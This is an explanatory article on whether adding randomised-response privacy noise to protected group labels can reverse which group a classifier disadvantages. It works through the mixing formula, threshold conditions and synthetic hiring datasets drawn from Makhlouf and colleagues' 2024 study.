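# Whether adding privacy noise to group membership can reverse which group a classifier disadvantages

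## Noised group labels and the measures used to judge a classifier

Banks, employers and courts use classifiers, which are programs that learn from past records to sort new cases into two outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan. Checking whether a classifier discriminates requires comparing how it treats different groups, and therefore a record of each person's protected attribute, such as sex or race. People have good reasons not to want such a record kept. One remedy is to alter the recorded group at random, person by person, before training the classifier. Any single entry may then be false, but the records as a whole still contain information about the groups. However, training on the altered records can produce a different classifier from training on the true ones, and the difference may affect some groups more than others.

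Suppose a firm trains a classifier on its past hiring decisions, with each applicant's true sex in the records, and the classifier accepts 50% of men and 20% of women. The firm then randomises the sex column, leaves the hiring decisions and CVs unchanged, and trains again with the same software. The new classifier accepts 50% of men and 80% of women, so men now trail by 30 percentage points, as women did before.

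*A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (Makhlouf, Stefanović, Arcolezi and Palamidessi, 2024) proves that adding privacy noise to group labels can reverse which group is disadvantaged by a classifier that follows the majority decision in its training data. It also constructs a dataset in which the reversed gap is larger than the original. Reversal requires enough noise and a proxy, meaning a feature whose distribution differs between the groups, as postcode often does between races. Without a proxy, and under the paper's other assumptions, noise on the group labels can shrink the gap or leave it unchanged but cannot reverse it.

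### Reasons for adding noise to group labels

Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) point out in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* that credit card companies may not ask applicants their race, yet must show that their decisions do not discriminate by race. In their example, married couples complained publicly that the Apple Card had given husband and wife very different credit limits despite their shared finances. To check its model, Apple would have had to guess customers' gender from other data, and such guesses can understate discrimination. Mozannar and colleagues propose that individuals instead release their group in randomised form, though they set aside whether the law would allow it.

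Holding the data is risky even where the law permits collecting it. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe how LinkedIn measures racial disparities in its own systems and list the risks of storing race labels. Someone could re-identify individuals from supposedly aggregate results or repurpose the data for discrimination, regulators could take an interest, and users could stop trusting the company. They add that the harm falls hardest on the people the measurement is meant to protect. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have volunteered their race or ethnicity, and the company randomises even those answers before using them.

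The strictest form of protection assumes that no data collector can be trusted. Typically, each person's own phone or computer adds noise to their label before sending it, so the collector never sees the original. Google has used this approach to gather data from Chrome, and Apple has used it to learn which emoji people type.

### Local differential privacy and randomised response

The formal guarantee behind the approach is local differential privacy. Take any randomising procedure L that turns a true value into a reported one. It satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every pair of true values v₁ and v₂ and every possible report y,

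P[L(v₁) = y] ≤ e^ε · P[L(v₂) = y].

For any report the collector receives, one true value can make that report at most e^ε times as likely as another. When the privacy parameter ε is small, the two probabilities are close, so the report reveals little about the true value. At ε = 0, the report is independent of the true value.

For a protected attribute A with two values, the standard procedure is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 to get honest answers to embarrassing survey questions. It reports the true group with probability

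p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the other group with probability 1 − p. The result is the noised label, A'. It is easy to check that the guarantee holds. A woman receives the label "woman" with probability p, and a man receives it with probability 1 − p. The first probability is p/(1 − p) times the second, which is exactly e^ε, so randomised response uses the whole allowance and no more. The chance of a false label is the same whatever the person's other features and whatever their outcome. Only the group column changes.

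ε is hard to interpret from the formula, so the table below lists some example values. The last column shows what share of the people recorded as members of a group really belong to it, assuming the group makes up 10% of the population.

| ε | e^ε | p (chance that a label is true) | Genuine members among those recorded in a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.574 | 13% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.731 | 23% |
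| 3 | 20.1 | 0.953 | 69% |

At ε = 3, fewer than 5% of labels are false. At ε = 0.3, about 43% are, so a label is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The last column matters for what follows. If 100 of 1,000 people are in the minority and ε = 1, about 73 of the 100 keep their true label, while about 242 of the other 900 receive the minority label by chance. A learner that selects everyone labeled as minority therefore gets about 315 people, more than three quarters of whom belong to the majority.

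Researchers test a wide range of noise levels. *A Systematic and Formal Study* covers ε from 16, where its results match those without noise, down to 0.1, where p is 0.525. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) tests true-label probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which for two groups correspond to ε of about 2.2, 1.4 and 0.85, and warns against adding much more noise because the estimated prices deteriorate.

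### Noise added by a trusted curator

In central differential privacy, by contrast, a trusted curator holds the true records and adds noise to what comes out of them, either published totals or the steps by which a model learns. It has its own literature on unequal harm. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a handwritten-digit classifier with only 500 examples of the digit 8. Adding privacy lowered its accuracy from 97% to 77% on 8s and from 99% to 98% on 2s. Pujol, McKenna and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data*, simulated allocating US school funds from noised counts and found that, at a very strict privacy setting, some districts received over 500 times their proportional share and others less than half.

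Under private training, a group's small size explains much of the unequal harm, but not all of it. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) also traces the harm to the limits that private training puts on each example's influence and to differences between the groups' features. By contrast, Makhlouf and Arcolezi's theorems on noised group labels hold regardless of which group is the minority.

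### Two models and one test set

Makhlouf and Arcolezi train two models to isolate the effect of the noise. They split the data into a training set and a test set, each containing the protected attribute A, the other features X and the true outcome Y. The baseline model learns from the original training set. The noise-trained model learns from a copy in which randomised response has replaced A with A'. Both use the same learning algorithm and settings. Both then make predictions for the same test set, with the true group as an input. Any difference between their predictions comes from the noise or from randomness in the learning algorithm, which repeated runs average out.

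The 2024 paper gives two reasons for testing on true group labels after training on noised ones. The model will probably receive true labels once it is in use, and proxies among the other features may reveal a person's group anyway. Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023) used the same arrangement earlier, in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, but they wanted to protect people in the training data from attacks that reconstruct their records or detect that they were in the data, which only requires noising the training set.

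Mozannar and colleagues construct a predictor that uses the noised label and treats the noised groups equally but discriminates between the true groups. A test on noised labels would not detect this discrimination.

The arrangement is realistic for an employer who knows each applicant's sex when deciding and worries about the stored training data, but much less so for the credit card company, because a lender that may not ask for race has no true label to give the model. The results describe how the noise affects a classifier that sees the true group when it decides, and they may not hold for one that sees a noised group or none.

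### Three gaps, with their signs

Write Ŷ = 1 when the model accepts a person and Ŷ = 0 when it refuses, and call the two groups A = 1 and A = 0. The acceptance gap, which the literature calls statistical disparity, is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates:

acceptance gap = P[Ŷ = 1 | A = 1] − P[Ŷ = 1 | A = 0].

The conditional gap makes the same comparison among people who share a profile x, that is, one combination of the features other than the protected attribute:

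conditional gap at x = P[Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = 1] − P[Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = 0].

A deterministic model gives everyone with the same group and profile the same prediction, so this gap can only be 1, 0 or −1.

The equal-opportunity gap looks only at people whose true outcome is positive, such as applicants who would have done the job well:

equal-opportunity gap = P[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1] − P[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0].

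For the noise-trained model the formulas keep the true A and replace Ŷ with that model's prediction, Ŷ'.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same set of decisions. Suppose 100 men (A = 1) and 100 women (A = 0) apply to the firm, and the only other feature is whether each applicant has experience.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 70, of whom 56 suited to the job | 30, of whom 27 suited |
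| Inexperienced | 30, of whom 14 suited | 70, of whom 3 suited |

The model accepts everyone with experience and nobody without. It accepts 70% of men and 30% of women, an acceptance gap of +0.40. Men and women with the same experience status are accepted at the same rate, so both conditional gaps are zero. The model accepts 56 of the 70 suited men (80%) and 27 of the 30 suited women (90%), so the equal-opportunity gap is −0.10. The model therefore disadvantages women under the acceptance gap, men under the equal-opportunity gap, and neither under the conditional gaps. Experience is a proxy that accounts for the entire acceptance gap. Measuring the equal-opportunity gap also requires knowing who was truly suited, but in many datasets Y is only what a past employer or judge decided, including any prejudice in that decision.

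Many studies would drop the minus sign in that last gap because they report absolute values. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025) defines each gap as the largest absolute difference between any two groups, and *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) also takes the absolute difference in acceptance rates. Using absolute values is sensible with more than two groups, since no single sign describes them all, but it hides reversals. The gap for the hiring classifier at the start went from +0.3 to −0.3, which is no change in absolute value. Had it ended at −0.2 instead, the absolute gap would have shrunk by a third, which would look like an improvement even though the firm had begun to reject men at a higher rate than women. Detecting a reversal between two groups therefore requires the sign. A reversal is a gap that has one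 sign under the baseline model and the opposite sign under the noise-trained one.

### Why earlier findings seemed to conflict

Before 2024, some papers reported that privacy harms fairness and others that it helps. Much of the disagreement arises because the papers use "privacy" to mean different operations. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh observe that the findings of harm come largely from central differential privacy, while studies that add noise to the protected attribute locally tend to find smaller gaps between groups. The papers also use different measures of fairness. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared the groups' accuracy, which can worsen for one group without changing which group is accepted more often. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, checked several measures under central differential privacy and found that harm on one does not imply harm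 on another, and that the pattern varies with the dataset.

Even with the operation and the measure fixed, privacy noise can widen or narrow the gap between groups, depending on the training method and the data. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2024) trained face classifiers with central privacy at ε of about 1. Adding privacy increased the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 0.56 to 0.77 under ordinary training, but reduced it from 0.51 to 0.06 under a method that concentrates on the worst-served group. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) finds that noise widens the difference between groups when it blurs the harder-to-classify group more, and narrows it when the easier group loses its advantage faster.

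In work on noised group labels, Arcolezi and colleagues found slightly improved fairness on three benchmark datasets. Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* that noising several sensitive attributes reduces disparity more than noising one. In a talk abstract, *On the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, Makhlouf concludes that fairness and privacy "can go hand in hand". She is also first author on the paper that proves a reversal possible. These results are consistent, because noise that narrows the gap between groups on a few datasets could still reverse it on data with a different distribution. No number of benchmarks could rule that out, which is a good reason to derive the noise's effect on the classifier's decisions from first principles.

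## How noise on group labels changes what a classifier learns

A classifier that receives both a person's group and their profile can learn to treat a man and a woman with identical CVs differently. It learns this by comparing how past male and female applicants with that CV fared. Randomised response relabels some of those men as women and vice versa, so the classifier compares two mixed groups instead. A single profile is enough to show the effect because, under the learning rule that Makhlouf and Arcolezi assume, the decision on one profile does not depend on the records of other profiles.

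### The surplus and the mixing formula

Suppose the firm's training data contain 1,000 past applicants, of whom 640 share a profile.

| | Hired | Not hired | Surplus (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 men (A = 1) | 170 | 30 | +0.14 |
| 440 women (A = 0) | 170 | 270 | −0.10 |

The hiring story is only an illustration, but the proportions come from a synthetic dataset in *A Systematic and Formal Study*. The last column gives the surplus, which for group a and profile x is

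Δₐ = P[Y = 1, X = x, A = a] − P[Y = 0, X = x, A = a],

where the probabilities are shares of all training records. For the men it is (170 − 30)/1,000. A positive surplus means that the firm hired most of the group's members with this profile, and a negative one means that it turned most of them down. Because the denominator is the whole training set and not the group, a large group with a mild tendency can have the same surplus as a small group with a strong one.

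Now randomise the sex column. Each label stays true with probability p, whether or not the firm hired the applicant, so on average the records labeled "man" include 170p + 170(1 − p) hired applicants and 30p + 270(1 − p) rejected ones. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 140p − 100(1 − p), which is p times the men's surplus plus 1 − p times the women's, counted in records. The same steps work for any numbers and for either label:

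Δ'₁ = pΔ₁ + (1 − p)Δ₀

Δ'₀ = pΔ₀ + (1 − p)Δ₁.

In this mixing formula, each noised surplus is a weighted average of the two true ones. The two noised surpluses add up to the same total as the true ones because relabeling doesn't add or remove records. The derivation would fail if the chance of a false label depended on the outcome, because hired and rejected applicants would then need different weights. Anyone who knows p can solve the two equations for the true surpluses, unless p is exactly one half, and some training methods that account for the noise start with this step.

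### The majority rule

Makhlouf and Arcolezi assume that the model accepts a group at a given profile when its surplus is zero or more, and rejects it otherwise. This means the model follows the majority decision among training records with the same group and profile. The baseline model applies this rule to Δ, and the noise-trained model applies it to Δ'. No other rule that uses only group and profile makes fewer errors on the training data, so the assumption reasonably describes a flexible learner with plenty of records.

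The majority rule describes a decision tree well. A tree splits the training records by one feature after another into final sets called leaves. According to *Decision Trees*, part of the documentation for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the tree predicts the most common outcome in the leaf that a new case falls into. If the tree keeps splitting until each leaf contains one group and one profile, it follows the majority rule exactly, except for ties. In a tie, scikit-learn predicts the lowest-numbered class, which is rejection when 0 codes rejection, whereas the paper's rule accepts. If users limit the tree's depth or set a minimum leaf size, men and women may fall into the same leaf and get the same decision even without noise.

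Makhlouf and Arcolezi ran their experiments with random forests, which combine many trees, each grown on a random sample of the records. The version in scikit-learn averages the trees' estimated probabilities instead of counting their votes. With few profiles and many records in each, that average should stay close to the group's actual hiring rate, so a forest should depart from the majority rule mainly when a group's outcomes are almost evenly split. Makhlouf and Arcolezi note that nearest-neighbour methods generalise the rule by taking the majority among similar records, not only identical ones.

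The rule poorly describes a logistic regression that gives sex a single weight. That weight applies to every profile, so the decision on one profile depends on the records of all the others. The rule also fails when the features are so detailed that most profiles occur once or never in training. A group with no records at a profile has a surplus of zero, so the rule would accept all its members there without any data to support the decision. Real learning algorithms use data from neighboring profiles in such cases, which the theorem below does not cover.

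### One profile as the noise increases

With true labels, the model accepts the men in the example and rejects the women, so the conditional gap is +1. The next table applies the mixing formula at several noise levels. It also gives the share of hired applicants under each label, which must be at least 50% for the model to accept applicants with that label.

| ε | Surplus, labeled men | Surplus, labeled women | Hired, labeled men | Hired, labeled women | Model accepts |
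|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | +0.140 | −0.100 | 85% | 39% | men only |
| 1 | +0.075 | −0.035 | 64% | 45% | men only |
| 0.5 | +0.049 | −0.009 | 59% | 49% | men only |
| 0.3 | +0.038 | +0.002 | 56% | 50.3% | both |
| 0 | +0.020 | +0.020 | 53% | 53% | both |

At ε = 1, more than a quarter of the labels are false, but no decision changes because the noise weakens the evidence against women in the training data without reversing it. At ε = 0.3, enough successful men are labeled "woman" to push that label's surplus just above zero, so the model accepts women too.

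The model accepts women when −0.10p + 0.14(1 − p) ≥ 0. Dividing by 1 − p and substituting e^ε for p/(1 − p) gives e^ε ≤ 0.14/0.10 = 1.4. The model's decision on women therefore changes at ε = ln 1.4, or about 0.34, where 42% of labels are false. The men's surplus is positive at every noise level, so the model always accepts them.

The same calculation applies whenever the two surpluses have opposite signs. Let r be the larger surplus divided by the smaller, ignoring signs. The group with the smaller surplus switches to the other group's decision around e^ε = r, when the share of false labels reaches 1/(1 + r). If one surplus is three times the other, 25% false labels are enough to cause the switch (ε of about 1.1). If it is ten times the other, 9% are enough (ε of about 2.3). If the two are equal in size, no positive ε changes either decision. The noise needed to change the model therefore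 depends heavily on the data, and a value of ε that changes no decision at one profile can change the decision at another.

### When both groups end up rejected

Suppose the sizes of the surpluses are swapped, so that men have +0.10 and women −0.14. This would happen if, for instance, the firm had hired 270 of the 440 men with this profile and 30 of the 200 women. The baseline model again accepts men and rejects women. The women's surplus now stays negative however much noise the firm adds, but the men's turns negative once there is enough noise to bring e^ε below 1.4. The model then rejects everyone with this profile.

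The conditional gap falls from +1 to 0 in both versions, so a fairness measure based only on the gap would rate them as equal improvements. But in the first version 440 women gain acceptance and nobody loses it, while in the second 440 men lose acceptance and no woman gains it. Accuracy falls by the same amount in both, because the number of applicants whose decision disagrees with the firm's record rises from 200 to 300 out of 640.

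The result also depends on the firm's cutoff. Suppose the original figures still hold, but the firm accepts only groups with a hiring rate of at least 80% at the profile, instead of 50%. Men pass with a rate of 85%, but the rate among people labeled "man" drops below 80% once about 5% of labels are false, which happens at ε of about 2.9. The firm then rejects both groups, although it accepted both on the same data under the majority rule.

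### Why a conditional gap cannot change sides

In these examples noise closed the gap. Makhlouf and Arcolezi prove that, with two groups and randomised response, the noise-trained model's conditional gap at any profile lies between the baseline gap and zero, inclusive, so noise cannot widen or reverse it.

Noise cannot create a conditional gap where the baseline model had none. If both surpluses are zero or more, any weighted average of them is too, so the noise-trained model accepts both groups. If both are negative, every weighted average is negative, so it rejects both.

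Suppose instead that the baseline model accepts group 1 and rejects group 0, which means that Δ₁ ≥ 0 and Δ₀ < 0. A reversal would require Δ'₁ < 0 and Δ'₀ ≥ 0, so group 1 would need the smaller noised surplus. But subtracting one line of the mixing formula from the other gives

Δ'₁ − Δ'₀ = (2p − 1)(Δ₁ − Δ₀).

The factor 2p − 1 is zero or positive because randomised response reports the true group at least half the time. The difference Δ₁ − Δ₀ is positive. Group 1's noised surplus is therefore never smaller than group 0's, so the gap cannot reverse. Swapping the group numbers proves the case where the baseline model favors group 0. Makhlouf and Arcolezi compare thresholds instead. For the gap to reverse, e^ε would have to be no greater than the ratio of the two surpluses and also less than its inverse. It would then be less than 1, which is impossible when ε is zero or more.

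This does not depend on the majority rule's 50% cutoff. Makhlouf and Arcolezi also show that, within a profile, the group with the higher rate of positive outcomes under true labels still has the higher rate under noised labels, as long as the labels retain some information. In the last two percentage columns of the table, the rates move closer together but do not cross. A model with any fixed cutoff, including 80%, therefore cannot accept the group with the lower rate while rejecting the one with the higher rate. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove a similar result for the positive rates of two groups in a whole dataset. Their result holds even when the groups have different error rates, provided that each group's labels are correct at least half the time.

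Epidemiologists see the same effect in studies that record some people's exposure to a hazard incorrectly. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* notes that when such errors are unrelated to the outcome, they bias the estimated risk towards no effect on average. One exception is when the same questionnaire measures both exposure and outcome, because errors in the two can then be correlated. Randomised response prevents this by design. Another exception can occur with more than two exposure categories, and the theorem here likewise depends on having only two groups.

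### The pooled decision

Noise moves the decisions for the two groups towards the one a model would make if it pooled all records with the profile. At ε = 0, the mixing formula gives both groups the surplus (Δ₁ + Δ₀)/2, which has the same sign as the surplus of the pooled records. The model then behaves as if it had never seen the protected attribute. Makhlouf and Arcolezi state this equivalence explicitly, and Makhlouf and colleagues had earlier pointed out that strong noise on the protected attribute amounts to deleting it while leaving its proxies in place.

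The classifier starts making the pooled decision for a profile well before the labels become useless. In the example, this happens at ε of about 0.34, and adding more noise doesn't change the decision. Since each profile has its own threshold, a model trained with moderate noise may treat men and women alike at some profiles and differently at others. The overall acceptance gap also depends on how many men and women have each profile, so it can change sign even when no gap within a profile does.

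The theorem holds whichever group is the majority, since its proof never uses the groups' sizes. Size does affect which group's decision wins, because a larger group tends to have a larger surplus, but the larger group doesn't always win. In the original example, women make up 440 of the 640 applicants, yet the pooled decision is to hire, as it is for men alone. The firm hired 170 men and rejected 30, a surplus of 140 hires, while it rejected 270 women and hired 170, a surplus of only 100 rejections.

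### How exact the threshold is with limited data

The mixing formula gives the average result of randomising the labels. In any one run, chance decides which records change label, and near the threshold this can matter more than ε. With 1,000 training records and ε = 0.3, the surplus of those labeled "woman" averages only about 2 records, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the model still rejects women in roughly four runs out of ten. With 100,000 records in the same proportions, this falls to about 4% of runs.

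The theorem's conclusion can fail by chance in a single run. At ε = 0.1 and 1,000 records, in about one run in 50, the noise relabels so many successful men and unsuccessful women that the model accepts women and rejects men. The proof excludes this by assuming that every run matches the average exactly, which is safe for profiles with many records but much less so for rare ones.

An experiment by Makhlouf and Arcolezi is consistent with this account. One of their synthetic datasets contains a profile with surpluses of +0.35 and −0.15, for which the formula predicts that the conditional gap drops from 1 to 0 at ε = 0.85. Averaged over 100 runs, the gap began to shrink at 0.85 but reached zero only with more noise. Random variation between runs would produce this gradual decline in the average.

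## How the acceptance gap changes sides

If the baseline model favors men at a given profile, noise cannot make it favor women at that profile, but it can still make the model favor women overall. This is because the acceptance gap depends both on how the model treats each group at each profile and on how many members of each group have that profile, and randomizing the group labels changes only how the model treats them.

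A difference in profiles can produce a gap by itself, as when a firm accepts everyone with experience and a larger share of men than of women has it. For a deterministic model, the acceptance gap is a sum over profiles. The share of men who have profile x is w₁(x), and the share of women who have it is w₀(x). Each profile adds the following amount to the gap.

| The model accepts | Contribution of profile x to the acceptance gap |
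|---|---|
| men only | w₁(x) |
| women only | −w₀(x) |
| both | w₁(x) − w₀(x) |
| neither | 0 |

Suppose a model accepts only the men with a certain profile, and adding noise leads it to accept the women too. If the profile is more common among women, its contribution to the acceptance gap (men's acceptance rate minus women's) changes from positive to negative, even though the model now treats men and women with that profile alike.

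### Why independent features prevent a reversal

If no feature is a proxy, each profile is equally common in both groups, so w₁(x) = w₀(x). A profile where the model accepts both groups then contributes nothing, and the acceptance gap is the average of the conditional gaps, weighted by how common each profile is. Noise either leaves a conditional gap unchanged or closes it. If all the nonzero conditional gaps have the same sign, their average can only move towards zero. Makhlouf and Arcolezi prove this: when the features are independent of the protected attribute, the noise-trained model's acceptance gap lies between the baseline gap and zero, inclusive.

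The requirement that the signs agree comes from an assumption about the data called uniform discrimination. If one group has a higher rate of positive outcomes at some profile, the other group must not have a higher rate at any profile. The argument for considering this natural is that a parole system that is harsher on an ethnic group for minor crimes would also be harsher on that group for major crimes, or at most fair.

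The theorem needs some such assumption. Suppose that 60% of men and 60% of women have profile 1, where the baseline model accepts only men, and that everyone else has profile 2, where it accepts only women. The gap is 60% minus 40%, or +0.20. Suppose also that the surpluses are +0.20 for men and −0.05 for women at profile 1, and −0.10 for men and +0.10 for women at profile 2. With ε below ln 4, about 1.39, the model accepts everyone at profile 1 and changes nothing at profile 2. It then accepts 60% of men and all women, so the gap becomes −0.40 even though the data contain no proxy.

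Real records do not always satisfy the assumption. In the German credit dataset, a standard benchmark of 1,000 loan applicants, about 89% of women and 79% of men with a poor credit history did not default. Among applicants with a good history, the figures were 59% of women and 68% of men. The 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are another example. Of the departments shown in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022), two accepted men at a higher rate and the rest accepted women at a higher rate.

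However, the proof needs only a weaker condition, that the baseline model never accepts only men at one profile and only women at another. In the German data, most applicants in each of the four combinations of sex and credit history did not default, so a majority-rule model using only those two features would accept everyone, with or without noise. The failure of uniform discrimination starts to matter when the model also uses other features and some of its decisions differ by sex.

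### What a proxy adds to the proof

Most real data contain proxies, and for this case Makhlouf and Arcolezi still assume uniform discrimination and prove a one-sided result. If men have the higher hiring rate at some profile, and therefore women have it at none, the noise-trained gap is no greater than the baseline gap. If women have the higher rate at some profile, the noise-trained gap is no smaller than the baseline gap. If the rates are equal at every profile, noise leaves the gap unchanged. Unlike the theorem for independent features, this one does not rule out the gap crossing zero.

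The proof considers each profile separately. If uniform discrimination favors men, the baseline model accepts both groups, rejects both or accepts only men, and noise can change its decisions only at profiles where it accepts only men. At these profiles, leaving aside exact ties, the men's surplus Δ₁ is positive and the women's surplus Δ₀ is negative. The table lists the possible outcomes there, with |Δ₀| denoting the absolute value of the women's surplus.

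| Condition | Noise-trained model accepts | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^ε ≤ Δ₁/\|Δ₀\| | both | w₁(x) | w₁(x) − w₀(x) |
| e^ε < \|Δ₀\|/Δ₁ | neither | w₁(x) | 0 |
| otherwise | men only | w₁(x) | w₁(x) |

Adding up the changes gives the new gap exactly:

noise-trained gap = baseline gap − (share of women who gain acceptance) − (share of men who lose it).

Both subtracted shares are zero or more, which proves the theorem. A reversal happens when together they exceed the baseline gap.

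Makhlouf and Arcolezi write the result differently, as a sum with one more term than in the case of independent features. This term adds up w₁(x) − w₀(x) over the profiles where women gain acceptance. It can be negative enough to bring the whole gap below zero. Without a proxy, every w₁(x) − w₀(x) is zero, so the term is zero too.

In slides from November 2023, Makhlouf stated that when the hiring rates are equal at every profile, the acceptance gap is zero with or without noise. The 2024 paper claims only that noise does not change the gap in that case. The later claim is correct, because equal hiring rates at every profile can still leave a gap when the groups have different profiles.

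### Dataset S3, where women gain acceptance

Makhlouf and Arcolezi built a synthetic dataset, S3, to produce a reversal. The table shows the dataset's published proportions scaled to 1,000 past job applicants, half men and half women.

| Profile | Men hired | Women hired | Surplus, men | Surplus, women | Baseline model accepts | Model trained with ε below 1.54 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
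| 0 | 30 of 270 | 0 of 100 | −0.21 | −0.10 | neither | neither |
| 1 | 170 of 200 | 170 of 370 | +0.14 | −0.03 | men only | both |
| 2 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | +0.03 | +0.03 | both | both |

Uniform discrimination holds because the firm hired men at a higher rate than women at profiles 0 and 1 and at the same rate at profile 2. The baseline model accepts the 230 of 500 men (46%) who have profile 1 or 2. Among women, it accepts only the 30 (6%) who have profile 2, so the acceptance gap is +0.40.

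At profiles 0 and 2 the two surpluses have the same sign, so no amount of noise changes a decision there. At profile 1 the mixing formula gives the records labeled "woman" a surplus of −0.03p + 0.14(1 − p). This surplus reaches zero at ε = ln(0.14/0.03), or about 1.54, where fewer than 18% of the labels are false. With more noise, the model accepts all 370 women with profile 1, and women's acceptance rate rises from 6% to 80%. The gap becomes 0.46 − 0.80 = −0.34.

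The decisions about men do not change. Men fall behind because the 74% of women with profile 1 all become accepted at once, far more than needed to close the gap of 40 percentage points. Since this one profile accounts for the entire change, the gap switches sides without ever being zero.

In Makhlouf and Arcolezi's experiment with random forests, the gap averaged 0.39 before noise and 0.33 in the other direction afterward, over 100 runs. Rounding in the published proportions and the random choice of test records could easily explain the difference of 0.01 from the exact figures.

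The majority rule accounts for much of the size of both gaps. The firm hired 46% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 6 percentage points. But it hired slightly fewer than half of the women with profile 1, so the baseline model rejects all 370. If the firm had hired 15 more of them, the baseline model would have accepted them all. Noise at ε = 1 has a similar effect because it raises the hiring rate among profile-1 records labeled "woman" from 46% to 52%.

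The firm would not notice the reversal by looking at the noised training data. At ε = 1, the records labeled "man" still have the higher hiring rate overall, by just under 3 percentage points. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh design privacy mechanisms to minimise this kind of difference in the training data. In S3 the difference shrinks but keeps its sign, while the gap in the model's decisions reverses. The model's accuracy, measured against the firm's own decisions, falls only from 77% to 74%, so it would do little to reveal the reversal either.

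### A constructed example where men lose acceptance

The gap can also reverse without any woman gaining. This hypothetical example, which is not from the 2024 paper, again has 500 men and 500 women.

| Profile | Men hired | Women hired | Surplus, men | Surplus, women | Baseline model accepts | Model trained with ε below 1.32 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 50 | −0.20 | −0.05 | neither | neither |
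| 1 | 120 of 200 | 50 of 250 | +0.04 | −0.15 | men only | neither |
| 2 | 100 of 100 | 160 of 200 | +0.10 | +0.12 | both | both |

The baseline model accepts 300 men (60%) and 200 women (40%), so the gap is +0.20. At profile 1, the women's surplus is larger in magnitude than the men's. The records labeled "man" have a surplus of 0.04p − 0.15(1 − p), which is negative when e^ε is below 0.15/0.04 = 3.75, or ε is below about 1.32. The model then rejects everyone with profile 1, so men's acceptance rate falls to 20%, women's stays at 40%, and the gap becomes −0.20.

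Makhlouf and Arcolezi attribute opposite signs to the additional term in their proof, which covers profiles where women gain acceptance. Here there are no such profiles, so the term is zero and cannot explain the reversal, although their theorem still applies. In the baseline model, profile 1 contributes +0.40 to the gap, and profile 2 contributes −0.20 because it is twice as common among women as among men. Noise removes profile 1's contribution but not profile 2's, so the gap becomes negative.

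In S3, 370 women gain acceptance and nobody loses it, while here 200 men lose acceptance and nobody gains it. In data with many profiles, gains and losses can occur at once.

### Better profiles and worse treatment

In both datasets, women have better profiles than men. In S3, 80% of women have profile 1 or 2, compared with 46% of men. In the constructed example, 40% of women and 20% of men have profile 2. The baseline model treats women worse than men at profile 1, which hides this advantage. Once noise removes the unequal treatment, the difference in profiles determines the gap.

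In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) measure how much of an acceptance gap the groups' different profiles explain and how much is due to unequal treatment. The explained part is the gap that would remain if men and women with the same profile were accepted at the same rate, the average of their two actual rates. In their example, a fictitious university accepts 41% of men and 19% of women. It has two programmes, medicine and computer science, and both favor men. Medicine accepts a smaller share of its applicants and attracts most of the women. The choice of programme explains 12 of the 22 percentage points, and unequal treatment accounts for the other 10.

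Applied to the two hiring datasets, the method gives these results:

| Model | Due to unequal treatment | Due to different profiles | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, baseline | +0.57 | −0.17 | +0.40 |
| S3, noise-trained | 0 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Constructed example, baseline | +0.45 | −0.25 | +0.20 |
| Constructed example, noise-trained | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The part of the gap due to profiles also changes size, because it depends on how many people the model accepts at each profile. But in both datasets it favors women before and after the noise.

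A proxy that favors men cannot produce a reversal in this way. In the Adult dataset, which records incomes in the United States, Žliobaitė and colleagues find that women work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. Suppose working hours were the only other feature and the model accepted people who work long hours. If more men than women worked such hours, the model would still accept men at a higher rate even if it ignored gender when comparing people with equal hours, so noise could shrink the gap but not reverse it.

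Whether the reversed gap is unfair to men is a separate question. By the standard of Žliobaitė and colleagues, the noise-trained model in S3 does not discriminate, because men and women with the same profile receive the same decision. They would instead object to forcing equal overall rates, which they call reverse discrimination. In the Adult data, for example, equal average incomes would mean paying men less than women for the same hours.

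Their standard only works if the features are legitimate grounds for the decision. They leave that judgement to the law or to experts in the field. If profile 1 in S3 recorded relevant experience, the firm could defend the gap of −0.34. If it recorded something common among women but irrelevant to the job, men could reasonably complain.

### The link to Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, an overall comparison disagrees with the comparisons inside every subgroup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. In early data, the fatality rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China, yet within every age group it was higher in China. The article calls such cases association reversal. It uses the name Yule's association paradox for the special case where the subgroups show no difference but the whole population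 does.

The Berkeley admissions are the best-known example involving discrimination. The university accepted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants in 1973, but researchers found no bias towards men in any department. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

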